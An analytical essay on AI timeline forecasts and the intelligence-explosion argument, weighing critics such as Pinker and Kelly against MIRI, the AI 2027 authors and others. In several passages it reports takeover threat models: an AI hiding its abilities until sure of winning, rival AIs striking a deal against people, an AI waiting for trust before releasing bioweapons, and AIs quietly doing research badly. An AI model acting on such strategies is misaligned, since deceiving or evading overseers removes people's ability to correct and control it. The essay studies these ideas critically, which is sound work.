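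The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for all this to happen, but readers often took it for the date by which the group expected it to have happened. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 12% chance reaches even odds only in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

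In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

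METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues use it to calculate that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and they use several methods to predict what comes next.

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
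| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from figures for one company. In the last method, fewer than 4% of the model's runs had produced a speedup that large by November, even with the most bullish author's assumptions. The February date therefore comes from unusual runs of a model that had just failed its most important test. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later.

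If the true speedup is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, rather than 1.7, AI's 80% share of the increase comes to a factor of about 1.2, and much of the reason for the revision disappears. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

Christiano has become much more worried too. In lectures in Toronto that November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed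 without precautions.

These are one person's judgements, and he did not derive them from a published model. They are notable because he had spent years arguing against sudden takeoff. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as calling the past three to six months "extremely alarming" for people who follow the field closely. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. If superintelligence arrived within a year, the world economy would not have time to complete a four-year doubling first, so any burst of growth that followed would make it a fast takeoff by his definition.

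Researchers who work on AI are more divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about when this automation would happen and how fast it would go, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people from the companies.

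This was not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined or did not reply, and they found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviews are better evidence about how researchers reason than about how many hold each view. They also suggest how a gradual takeoff could look sudden. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models in-house once the models could do AI research, mostly to preserve their lead or because computing power is scarce. Outsiders might then see two years of steady progress all at once, when a company released a model or somebody leaked it.

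METR has also run a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. It started from the premise that in "under a decade" agents might match people at challenging research projects lasting months, and that many years of progress might then fit into months. The AI Futures Project now expects such agents in about a year.

### The sceptics' forecasts

Some sceptics don't expect a takeoff that anyone could date. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no particular level of ability has special significance, that reaching AGI will have no immediate effect on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. The first claim is probably right, and Christiano's view implies something similar. The second claim is much less convincing for AI research than for the rest of the economy. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but an AI company can use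 it to help develop the next model the day training ends.

AI Impacts took a narrower position in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Its researchers measured a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. No argument had convinced them that a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but they considered the question open. This counts against Yudkowsky's version of takeoff but has little bearing on Christiano's or the AI Futures Project's, which don't require a jump.

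*My AI predictions for 2027* predicted that the *AI 2027* scenario would have failed by Christmas 2027. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the whole team already expected things to take longer than that. *My AI predictions for 2027* also compared a language model to a person who has to solve a deep problem while losing all memory of it every ten seconds, and who can write down only one word each time. The comparison leaves out that the model can reread everything it has written, and it looks weaker now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Naam's objection, that the feedback loop is still several times too weak, is a better reason to doubt a takeoff in 2027 because it doesn't depend on a fixed limit to what models can do.

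### How earlier forecasts have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 and found that the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey erred in the same directions. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they predicted only about half of the AI companies' revenue.

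The scenario did worst on AI's help with research, the measure that matters most here. In February the group estimated that this help had reached only 17% of what it had predicted, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November it calculated from METR's figures that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. AI did improve a great deal in those nine months, but such a large swing also shows that nobody could measure the speedup well.

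Within a year, Greenblatt overestimated and then underestimated the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by that August, but they fell well short. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours, and that autumn METR found a much larger acceleration than he had expected.

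Kokotajlo's dates have moved back and forth. His median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his group was writing *AI 2027*. By early 2026 he expected full automation of coding, an earlier milestone, only in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little but added a method, because nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. The method estimates how long programmers' gain in speed from AI takes to double, then extends the trend. A speedup of 1.5 times is a gain of 0.5, which doubles to 1 (a speedup of two times) and then to 2 (three times). Three months later the group moved its forecasts by more than a year in response to METR's report.

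The group's forecast for 2027 should be treated as tentative, because a date that moves by more than a year after one report could move back just as far after the next. Revising a forecast this way is still better than never changing it.

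## Whether the argument says that infinite intelligence becomes infinite power

The AI Futures Project predicts AI that beats the best people at research and then at virtually everything else. Many people who hear the argument second-hand think it makes a much bigger claim, that AI will become infinitely intelligent and therefore infinitely powerful. People repeat that claim without attributing it to anyone, and the best-known proponents do not put their case that way. But critics have published close versions of both the claim about intelligence and the claim about power, and they had some reason to.

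### Versions in print

Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, gave the fullest early version in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Among the assumptions Davis thought Bostrom relied on were that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity" that a single number can measure, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, and that great intelligence amounts to "virtual omnipotence". Davis explained in a footnote that by "infinite" he meant limited only by the finite size of the universe and similar considerations, so even he wasn't accusing Bostrom of believing in a literal infinity.

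In his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly writes that the core belief behind superhuman AI is "that intelligence has an infinite scale", and that believers expect a "near-infinite intelligence" to solve humanity's major problems quickly. More recent critics use religious language. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks a narrative in which "God-like" superintelligence is inevitable, and Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, dismisses fears of "all-powerful AI models". In casual versions of the argument online, AI improves itself infinitely until it is godlike.

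The most prominent exchange on the subject began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he called such debates a spectator sport and set out his arguments. Alexander quotes and answers them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and AI, and finally to a superintelligence "consisting of perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

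Pinker replied again on 23 November, in a piece that Quillette listed as a 52-minute read. In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. According to Robbins, they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

Pinker's complaint raises the questions of how intelligent AI could become and how much an intelligent AI could do. The rationalists can be right even if both answers are finite. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out three claims that many of them believe: AI will soon take over most AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will then transform the world very fast, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. These claims are bold, but a century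 of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup, not an infinite one. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper described the end point of Good's explosion as "vastly exceeding human intelligence", which is also finite.

### Where improvement would level off

Alexander replies that he needs no special theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He accepts that progress will "no doubt asymptote eventually", or level off, but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human ability.

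The first step isn't quite a proof, because a series can keep rising without ever passing a given level, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 never reaches 1. Alexander therefore depends on his second step, that we have no reason to put the limit near us, and he supports it with Pinker's record. By 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 got it right, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who places the limit at whatever the latest model can do, but it is much weaker evidence that another thousandfold improvement is possible.

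Bostrom, the original target of the charge, had also allowed for a limit. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that he never wrote that intelligence could be infinite. His book includes an equation that goes to infinity after 18 months, but he warns that improvement would get harder as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* also says that Bostrom clearly doesn't believe in an infinite quantity, but adds that Davis was making a more sophisticated point.

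Davis expected Bostrom to say that the equation was only a simplification, and replied in advance that the argument relies on it. Without a single number that rises smoothly, he argued, we lose much of the reason to expect the step from human to superhuman intelligence to be quick. This is fair as far as speed goes, since the shape of the curve determines whether progress accelerates. But the curve can be steep between human level and a thousand times human level and flat after that, so the prediction of superintelligence doesn't depend on reaching infinity.

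Some sceptics have tried to refute the argument by proving that self-improvement has a limit. *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper its author posted on LessWrong for comment, models an AI as a reasoner that makes predictions from data, and shows that it can improve its predictions only so far by changing itself. One commenter replied that it was "already widely accepted" that self-improvement would eventually end, and that a limit is no comfort if it is far above human level. Another compared mould in a fridge with a nuclear explosion. Both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but only the mould does so before outgrowing the fridge. The paper concedes that it is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

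Self-improvement can have a limit and still take an AI well past the best human researchers. Suppose an AI gets as much research done as the best human team, and then goes through five rounds of improvement in which each gain is half the size of the last. If the first gain is 100%, the next four are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. Compounded, these gains give 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × 1.0625, or about 4.5 times the output of the human team. Even if the rounds went on forever, the AI's output would never pass 4.8 times the team's.

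| Size of the first gain | Output after five rounds, compared with the human team | Limit if the rounds never ended |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |
| 100% | 4.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000% | 845 times | About 1,490 times |

Returns diminish equally fast in every row, and every row has a ceiling. In the first row, the series Chalmers worried about, AI ends up slightly better than people, and in the last it ends up beyond anything we have experience of. The difference comes from the size of the early gains, and we can't work out that size from a general argument about limits. A first gain of 1,000% is a very generous assumption, but an AI with smaller gains could also get far above human level if they shrank by less than half each time.

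A commenter on *Don't Fear the Reaper* counted about 30 ways in which an AI could improve, from better hardware to new architectures, and supposed that each would level off after a fivefold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to nearly a billion trillion, but they multiply only if each one speeds up the whole system. When an improvement affects only one part, the other parts soon limit the system's speed, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The same commenter thought that even a thousandfold improvement would make an AI rather dangerous, which is much easier to defend.

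### Whether people are near the ceiling

In The Technium, Kelly asks the better question, which is where the limit of intelligence lies. He argues that no known physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence presumably has a maximum too. He sees no evidence that we aren't already at that maximum, and suggests that it may be only slightly above us.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to its case that AI threatens human extinction, gives several reasons to doubt that AI will stop near human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Anatomy limits the human brain: Good noted the weight of the head, and *The Problem* adds the width of the birth canal. Evolution had little time to improve abilities such as mental arithmetic, which our ancestors barely used. In games such as Go, AI spent little or no time at the level of the best professionals before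 surpassing them.

The hardware comparison is only suggestive, since a switch that flips faster doesn't necessarily think better. Go is as special a case here as it was in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet. The point about brains is stronger, because it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind were small enough to fit through a pelvis and ran on about as much electricity as a light bulb. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, reaches the same conclusion. It considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, but says that the Singularity is not imminent.

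Kelly and Pinker also deny that intelligence is one thing that can go up or down. Kelly points out that a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, though it is otherwise no match for us. He thinks AI will surpass people in many ways, but that no single AI will do everything better. Bostrom partly agreed. MIRI quotes him imagining an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and saying that we would have no idea what it could do, since it might merely contain very good programs for taking IQ tests.

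Alexander answers that mental abilities tend to rise together. In people, they are correlated closely enough that psychologists summarize them with one general factor. Researchers have found similar factors in rats and across species of primates and birds. Newer AI models are also better than older ones at tasks as different as translation, sonnets and political forecasting. This is weaker evidence for a general factor, because newer models also had more computing power and data, which could have improved each ability separately. Similarly, taller schoolchildren know more words, but only because they are older. To show a general factor in AI, one would have to compare models of the same age that were trained with similar amounts of computing power and data.

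A mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others can still be better than people at nearly all the problems that matter. But Chalmers assumes that an AI's other abilities would rise along with its research ability, and Pinker is right that this isn't guaranteed. A future AI could be a superb researcher and a poor negotiator, which would affect what it could do with its intelligence.

### What an intelligent AI would still need

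Power is the ability to make things happen, including things other people oppose. It isn't the same as intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann, who comes up in the LessWrong discussion as a benchmark of human genius, advised the American government on nuclear weapons but had no authority over their use.

Some definitions of intelligence remove the difference between intelligence and power. Bostrom is interested in intelligence as an ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, and in that sense more intelligence does mean more power. But then we have to ask whether better AI research produces that kind of intelligence. In its reply to Davis, MIRI admits that his assumption about power is either too strong or, if "intelligence" just names a kind of power, trivial.

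Davis thinks biology gives little support for a link between intelligence and power. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. Brains grew enormously before humans evolved, with no spectacular gain in power until the last, comparatively small increase in size. MIRI replies that our intelligence and accumulated knowledge give us a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, although we are not all-powerful. It considers the elephant a bad guide to AI because the gaps Bostrom describes, such as thinking a million times faster, are much larger than any between mammals.

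Human power has depended on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. For most of the time that people have had modern brains, they lived in small bands and did not dominate the planet. They became powerful as they grew more numerous and built up tools. An AI would start with access to much of what people have written down, so it could skip most of that history, but it would still need tools. To become powerful, it would have to think fast, run many copies, acquire machines and money, and face weaker rivals. It would not need unlimited speed, copies or resources.

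### Fast thinking and slow experiments

Davis writes that speed matters little, because a slower machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can do by taking ten times as long. MIRI replies that saving time is exactly what worries Bostrom. At a million times human speed, an AI would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Someone who went back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology could plausibly dominate that world, and their only advantage would be a thousand years' start.

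MIRI uses a more modest number in *The Problem*. It says we should expect a superintelligence to at least match a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. Such a nation would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week.

Pinker's objection applies here, because two hundred years of thinking amounts to two hundred years of progress only if science needs nothing besides thought. In The Technium, Kelly calls the belief that thought is enough "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the experiments that would settle the matter have not been done. He also argues that an AI could not review every past fission experiment and design a working fusion reactor in a day.

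Waiting limits MIRI's scientists just as it limits AI researchers who are short of chips. If half of a ten-year project is spent waiting for experiments, the project still takes about five years even if the AI does the other half 10,000 times faster. To finish in a year, the AI has to cut the experimental time by four fifths.

MIRI concedes that speeding up one part of a task doesn't speed up the whole task by the same factor. A car that goes a hundred times faster does not get the shopping done a hundred times faster. But MIRI expects a fast thinker to need fewer tests. Software developers at Google try several designs a day because each test is cheap, whereas the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because a launch is expensive. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do, every experiment would seem as slow as a space launch, so it would have time to prepare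 each one as thoroughly. MIRI also expects such a mind to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which act and reproduce faster than anything on a human scale.

How well this works must vary from field to field. The Navier–Stokes problem needed no laboratory. AI can now predict the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to spend months determining one at a time, but it learned from the many thousands of structures they had already measured. The example supports both sides, because the AI depended on those experiments but can now predict results that would have required many more. Greater intelligence would help far less with a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. In its earlier reply to Davis, MIRI acknowledged a similar limit in physics. If a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of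 thought, and people could more easily notice and regulate the project.

Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring omniscience, because knowledge of the world has to come from the world. Nor should anyone take the figure of two hundred years a week as a literal forecast. But human scientists also have to wait for their experiments, and they may choose them less well than an AI would, so the objection can't show that an AI would be no better at science. In the *TasteVal* tests, Claude Opus 5.5 already got more out of its experimental budget than the experts did, though only on small problems in machine learning.

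### Copies, machines and money

An AI only as good as the best human experts could still be powerful, because copying it would multiply its other skills just as it multiplies research effort. Every new surgeon needs over a decade of training, but a company has to train an AI only once to make many copies. This version of the argument requires only a great many very capable copies that work quickly and share whatever one of them learns. The copies would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one is likely to fool the rest.

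All these copies would run on somebody else's computers. An AI cannot manufacture a chip or a virus just by thinking, so it has to control machines, or hire or persuade people. Davis wants to prevent this by having conventional programs, whose behaviour people understand well, run the power grid and the nuclear weapons, and by giving every advanced computer an off switch that it cannot reach. He considers this very easy, since we build the machines.

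Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar but broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They point out that people became powerful through technology rather than better brains, and that AI is another technology people can use. An AI should therefore be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Whether a capable AI becomes powerful then depends largely on how much control people choose to give it.

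This is the best objection to the second half of the summary, because it identifies the decisions that people can still make. It also leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For instance, if an AI became far better than any human at persuasion, one of the main barriers between intelligence and power would be much lower.

The usual reply is that people will hand over control because they benefit from doing so. MIRI observes that an AI buried underground without a network connection would be safe and useless. Companies want AI to have a large effect on the world, so they give it the access it needs. People hand over control for the same reason in the ending of *AI 2027* in which everyone dies. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes this ending at the start of his second reply as an example of how these stories go. The AI waits until people believe they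 have solved the problem of controlling it. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. It spends months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and doesn't release biological weapons until 2030.

The scenario does not describe an omnipotent AI, though Pinker finds it preposterous and one may doubt nearly every step of it. The AI reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, but then needs more than two years, people's trust and an enormous amount of industrial equipment before it can do without people. Events could go differently at each of these points, and Davis's off switch might work at several of them if someone knew there was a reason to press it.

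### Weaker rivals

Power is relative, so an AI would only have to be stronger than whoever tried to stop it. MIRI compares a conflict between people and a superintelligence to a war between an 11th-century army and a modern one. The modern army would win even though its fuel and ammunition are limited.

MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who compares the world to a larger chessboard. Chess programs running on a laptop already beat every human player, and Russell expects machines eventually to make better moves than we do in the world as well. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would start without an army, a factory or a legal right to own anything, and the better player loses if the handicap is large enough. MIRI replies that real life allows far more kinds of move than chess, so people could prepare for a hundred attacks and miss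 the one that came. That is true, but the defenders would also have more kinds of move.

People might also have AI on their side. Hanson's old argument was that improvements leak between competitors, and today several companies have models of similar ability. If the second-best AI is only a few months behind the best and works for somebody else, the best AI would face a rival with similar abilities. This protects people only as long as the other AIs side with them. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems strike a deal with each other instead.

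MIRI also argues that an AI could prepare many ways of taking over and that "only one of them needs to work". With ten independent attempts that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But suppose the AI tries one plan at a time, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of alerting people, who then shut the AI down for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is then at most about one in three, however many plans it has. MIRI would answer that a superintelligence would hide its abilities and not act until it was nearly certain to win. That is sensible for an AI that can wait, but an AI may be unable to wait if a competitor with different goals is about to overtake it.

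None of this shows that people would keep control. A one-in-three chance of losing it permanently would be appalling, and the numbers are invented. But the example shows how much the conclusion depends on other premises. Someone can accept that AI will become far more intelligent than we are and still disagree with MIRI about the outcome, because they hold different views about experiments, access or rival systems. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do nothing drastic soon. Alexander, who expects superintelligence about as firmly as they do, has put the risk from AI at between one in five and one in three.

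### Why the summary caught on

The grand language that critics object to does appear in rationalist writing. In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He didn't claim it would know that the theory was true, and thinking of a hypothesis is far from omniscience. But a reader who concluded that he expected thought to achieve almost everything with almost no experiment would not have misread him badly.

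Nanotechnology had a similar effect. In a scenario rationalists have long told, an AI takes over computers on the internet, uses them to design molecule-sized machines, has somebody manufacture the first few, and then turns a stretch of bedrock into a supercomputer. *The Problem* contains a later, milder version, in which self-replicating machinery multiplies so fast that its waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

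The arithmetic of copying is correct. A machine that weighs one gram and can build a copy of itself needs only about 50 doublings to reach a billion tonnes, which takes seven weeks if it doubles every day. But the arithmetic leaves out the difficult parts. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes, yet they haven't buried the planet in billions of years because they run out of food. A machine that copies itself also needs materials and energy, and nobody has built one that can make all its own parts from raw materials. MIRI may be right that a superintelligence could solve these problems, but to readers who doubt it, this step looks like magic, so it is natural for them to call it "infinite power".

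The promised benefits also sounded unlimited. Davis quotes Bostrom as expecting a superintelligence to virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and, if it ruled the world, the risk of war. Bostrom suggested that philosophers might leave their problems for it to solve. The equations add to this impression, because a graph that goes straight up to infinity is more memorable than the warning underneath that the formula will stop applying. Ord argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

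The word "godlike" is also confusing, because people use it for anything far beyond their own ability. Smith writes that AI went from useless to "godlike" at mathematics, meaning that it solved some very hard problems. He also uses the word for the AI in Vernor Vinge's science fiction, which improves itself almost instantly once it passes a certain threshold. An AI could be godlike in the first sense without resembling Vinge's.

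Supporters of the argument would do well to drop the word "infinite" and say how much time and equipment each step of their scenarios would take. Critics can refute the infinite version too easily, without saying where they think AI will level off. Pinker makes a good point about experiments, but it needs a better argument than the charge of omniscience.

### Overwhelming ability without an explosion

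Nearly every discussion of AI safety that Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is close and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. In November 2026 he wrote that he had grown "increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion", and asked whether an intelligence explosion would really matter.

Whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating may matter less than both sides assume, because AI could become overwhelmingly capable even if it doesn't. In Forethought's example of a fading loop, progress went a long way even as it slowed down. The same can happen if an AI starts out getting half as much research done as the best human team. If its output takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, it gets sixteen times as much done as the team after a little more than eight years, even though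 the feedback loop fails every test that economists apply to it.

An AI that obeys its owners could also be dangerous. A government or company with sixteen times the research capacity of its rivals could use such a system to do a great deal of harm. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would confer, and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk.

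An explosion would leave people less time to respond. If AI pulls ahead of people over eight years, companies can study each model before they build the next, and legislatures can pass laws and replace the bad ones. People will probably have to rely on whatever rules and safeguards exist at the start if it happens in eight months.

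## Other misreadings, by critics and by supporters

Someone who doesn't read the argument as involving infinity can still misunderstand how the feedback loop works or how much follows from it. Several of the critics' mistakes began with things rationalists wrote, and supporters make mistakes of their own.

### Whether the AI has to want to improve

In October 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb attacking the fear of superintelligence. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk on his website Idle Words, lists six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed. The first five are that thinking minds exist, that the brain is an ordinary physical object, that minds much smarter than ours are possible, that computers can still get much faster, and that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics. He treated these fairly, saying that the smartest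 possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that we don't know how to find out. The sixth is that an AI, whatever its goals, is "going to want to improve itself". Cegłowski called this the most "unabashedly American" of the six and illustrated it with a picture of a motivational speaker.

The sixth premise has a source in earlier work. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote in 2012 that an AI better than people at designing AI might have self-improvement as an "instrumental goal", meaning something useful for almost any other goal, as money is for people.

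But the loop can run without any such goal, because people already want better AI and can tell their models to work on it. In 2023, Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, described researchers delegating some of their work to existing models and so designing the next models faster. Anthropic now says it is delegating a growing share of AI development in this way. Jeff Clune, whose laboratory worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to pursue self-improving AI. The motives in this case are Clune's, and he admits in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the dangers.

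Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Even if he is right, AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training. An AI's goals matter much more to what it would do with its abilities than to whether it could gain them.

What an AI wants could also slow recursive self-improvement. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a smarter successor as people do. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on. Giving both the same goal may not help, because if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first AI has built a stronger competitor. Salib therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer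 to stop improving until they knew how to control their successors, and that progress would plateau for a time "if AIs have their way".

So far AI models have had no choice, and a company would probably retrain a model that refused to help. Salib's argument would become important if AI did most of the research with little supervision and could quietly do it badly. That is a real possibility, but it gives no reason to think the loop cannot start.

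### One program or a succession of models

The Deep Dish's summary of what "AI doomers" believe describes a human-level AI that starts rewriting its own source code as soon as people build it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also pictures a single mind in *Why computers won’t make themselves smarter*, where he asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people and describes it in IQ points. The LessWrong wiki offers some support for this picture, since its entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system that adjusts "its own functionality".

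A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates the two ideas. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and develop better AIs, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. In "hard RSI", an AI changes its own design but keeps all its memories and goals. The post suggests that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. The argument described here needs only easy RSI, which continues what AI companies already do.

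This also answers Salvaggio's question about the "self". The self is the line of models together with the company that builds them. Burtsev draws the same boundary, around a research system that may include people, computers and testing procedures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that when AI does AI research, improvement compounds "across systems, not within one".

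Salvaggio has a better objection, which this answer does not rebut. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. Because many agents are copies of one model, he expects them to converge on the same ideas. His main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to Salvaggio, they also failed to change course when an approach had obviously stopped working.

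Two papers are a small sample, but other work supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In one study of literary translation, repeated revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. Self-improvement works best where something independent checks the result, such as a proof checker or a set of tests. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that over two thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed aim at a target a machine can check.

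The microphone comparison therefore needs correcting. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a loop goes wrong because it lacks an independent test of correctness, not merely because it lacks people. A Go program can generate all its own practice games because the rules still determine who won, and AI companies can similarly test how well a new network predicts unseen text. Salvaggio's objection applies to the parts of research that nobody has a good way to test, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. If those parts stay hard to automate, people will have to keep doing them, which will slow the loop.

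### A mechanism as well as a curve

Many people first encounter the argument as a chart. In *泡沫将裂？*, the Chinese writer 不懂经也叔的Rust (2026) describes a bar chart, labeled with the names of Claude models, in which Anthropic's code per engineer rises sharply, and says that readers will naturally feel that this is really happening. Some supporters also start with the trend. Mowshowitz writes that "a naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away, and Cotra uses the same phrase about superintelligence. A critic could easily conclude that the argument rests entirely on extrapolation.

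Good argued in 1965 that better AI would do better AI research, which is a claim about a cause, and he had no trend to extrapolate. Whether that cause makes progress speed up or slow down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and whether anything else research needs runs short. The evidence on those questions comes from research budgets, experiments and staff numbers as much as from benchmark scores.

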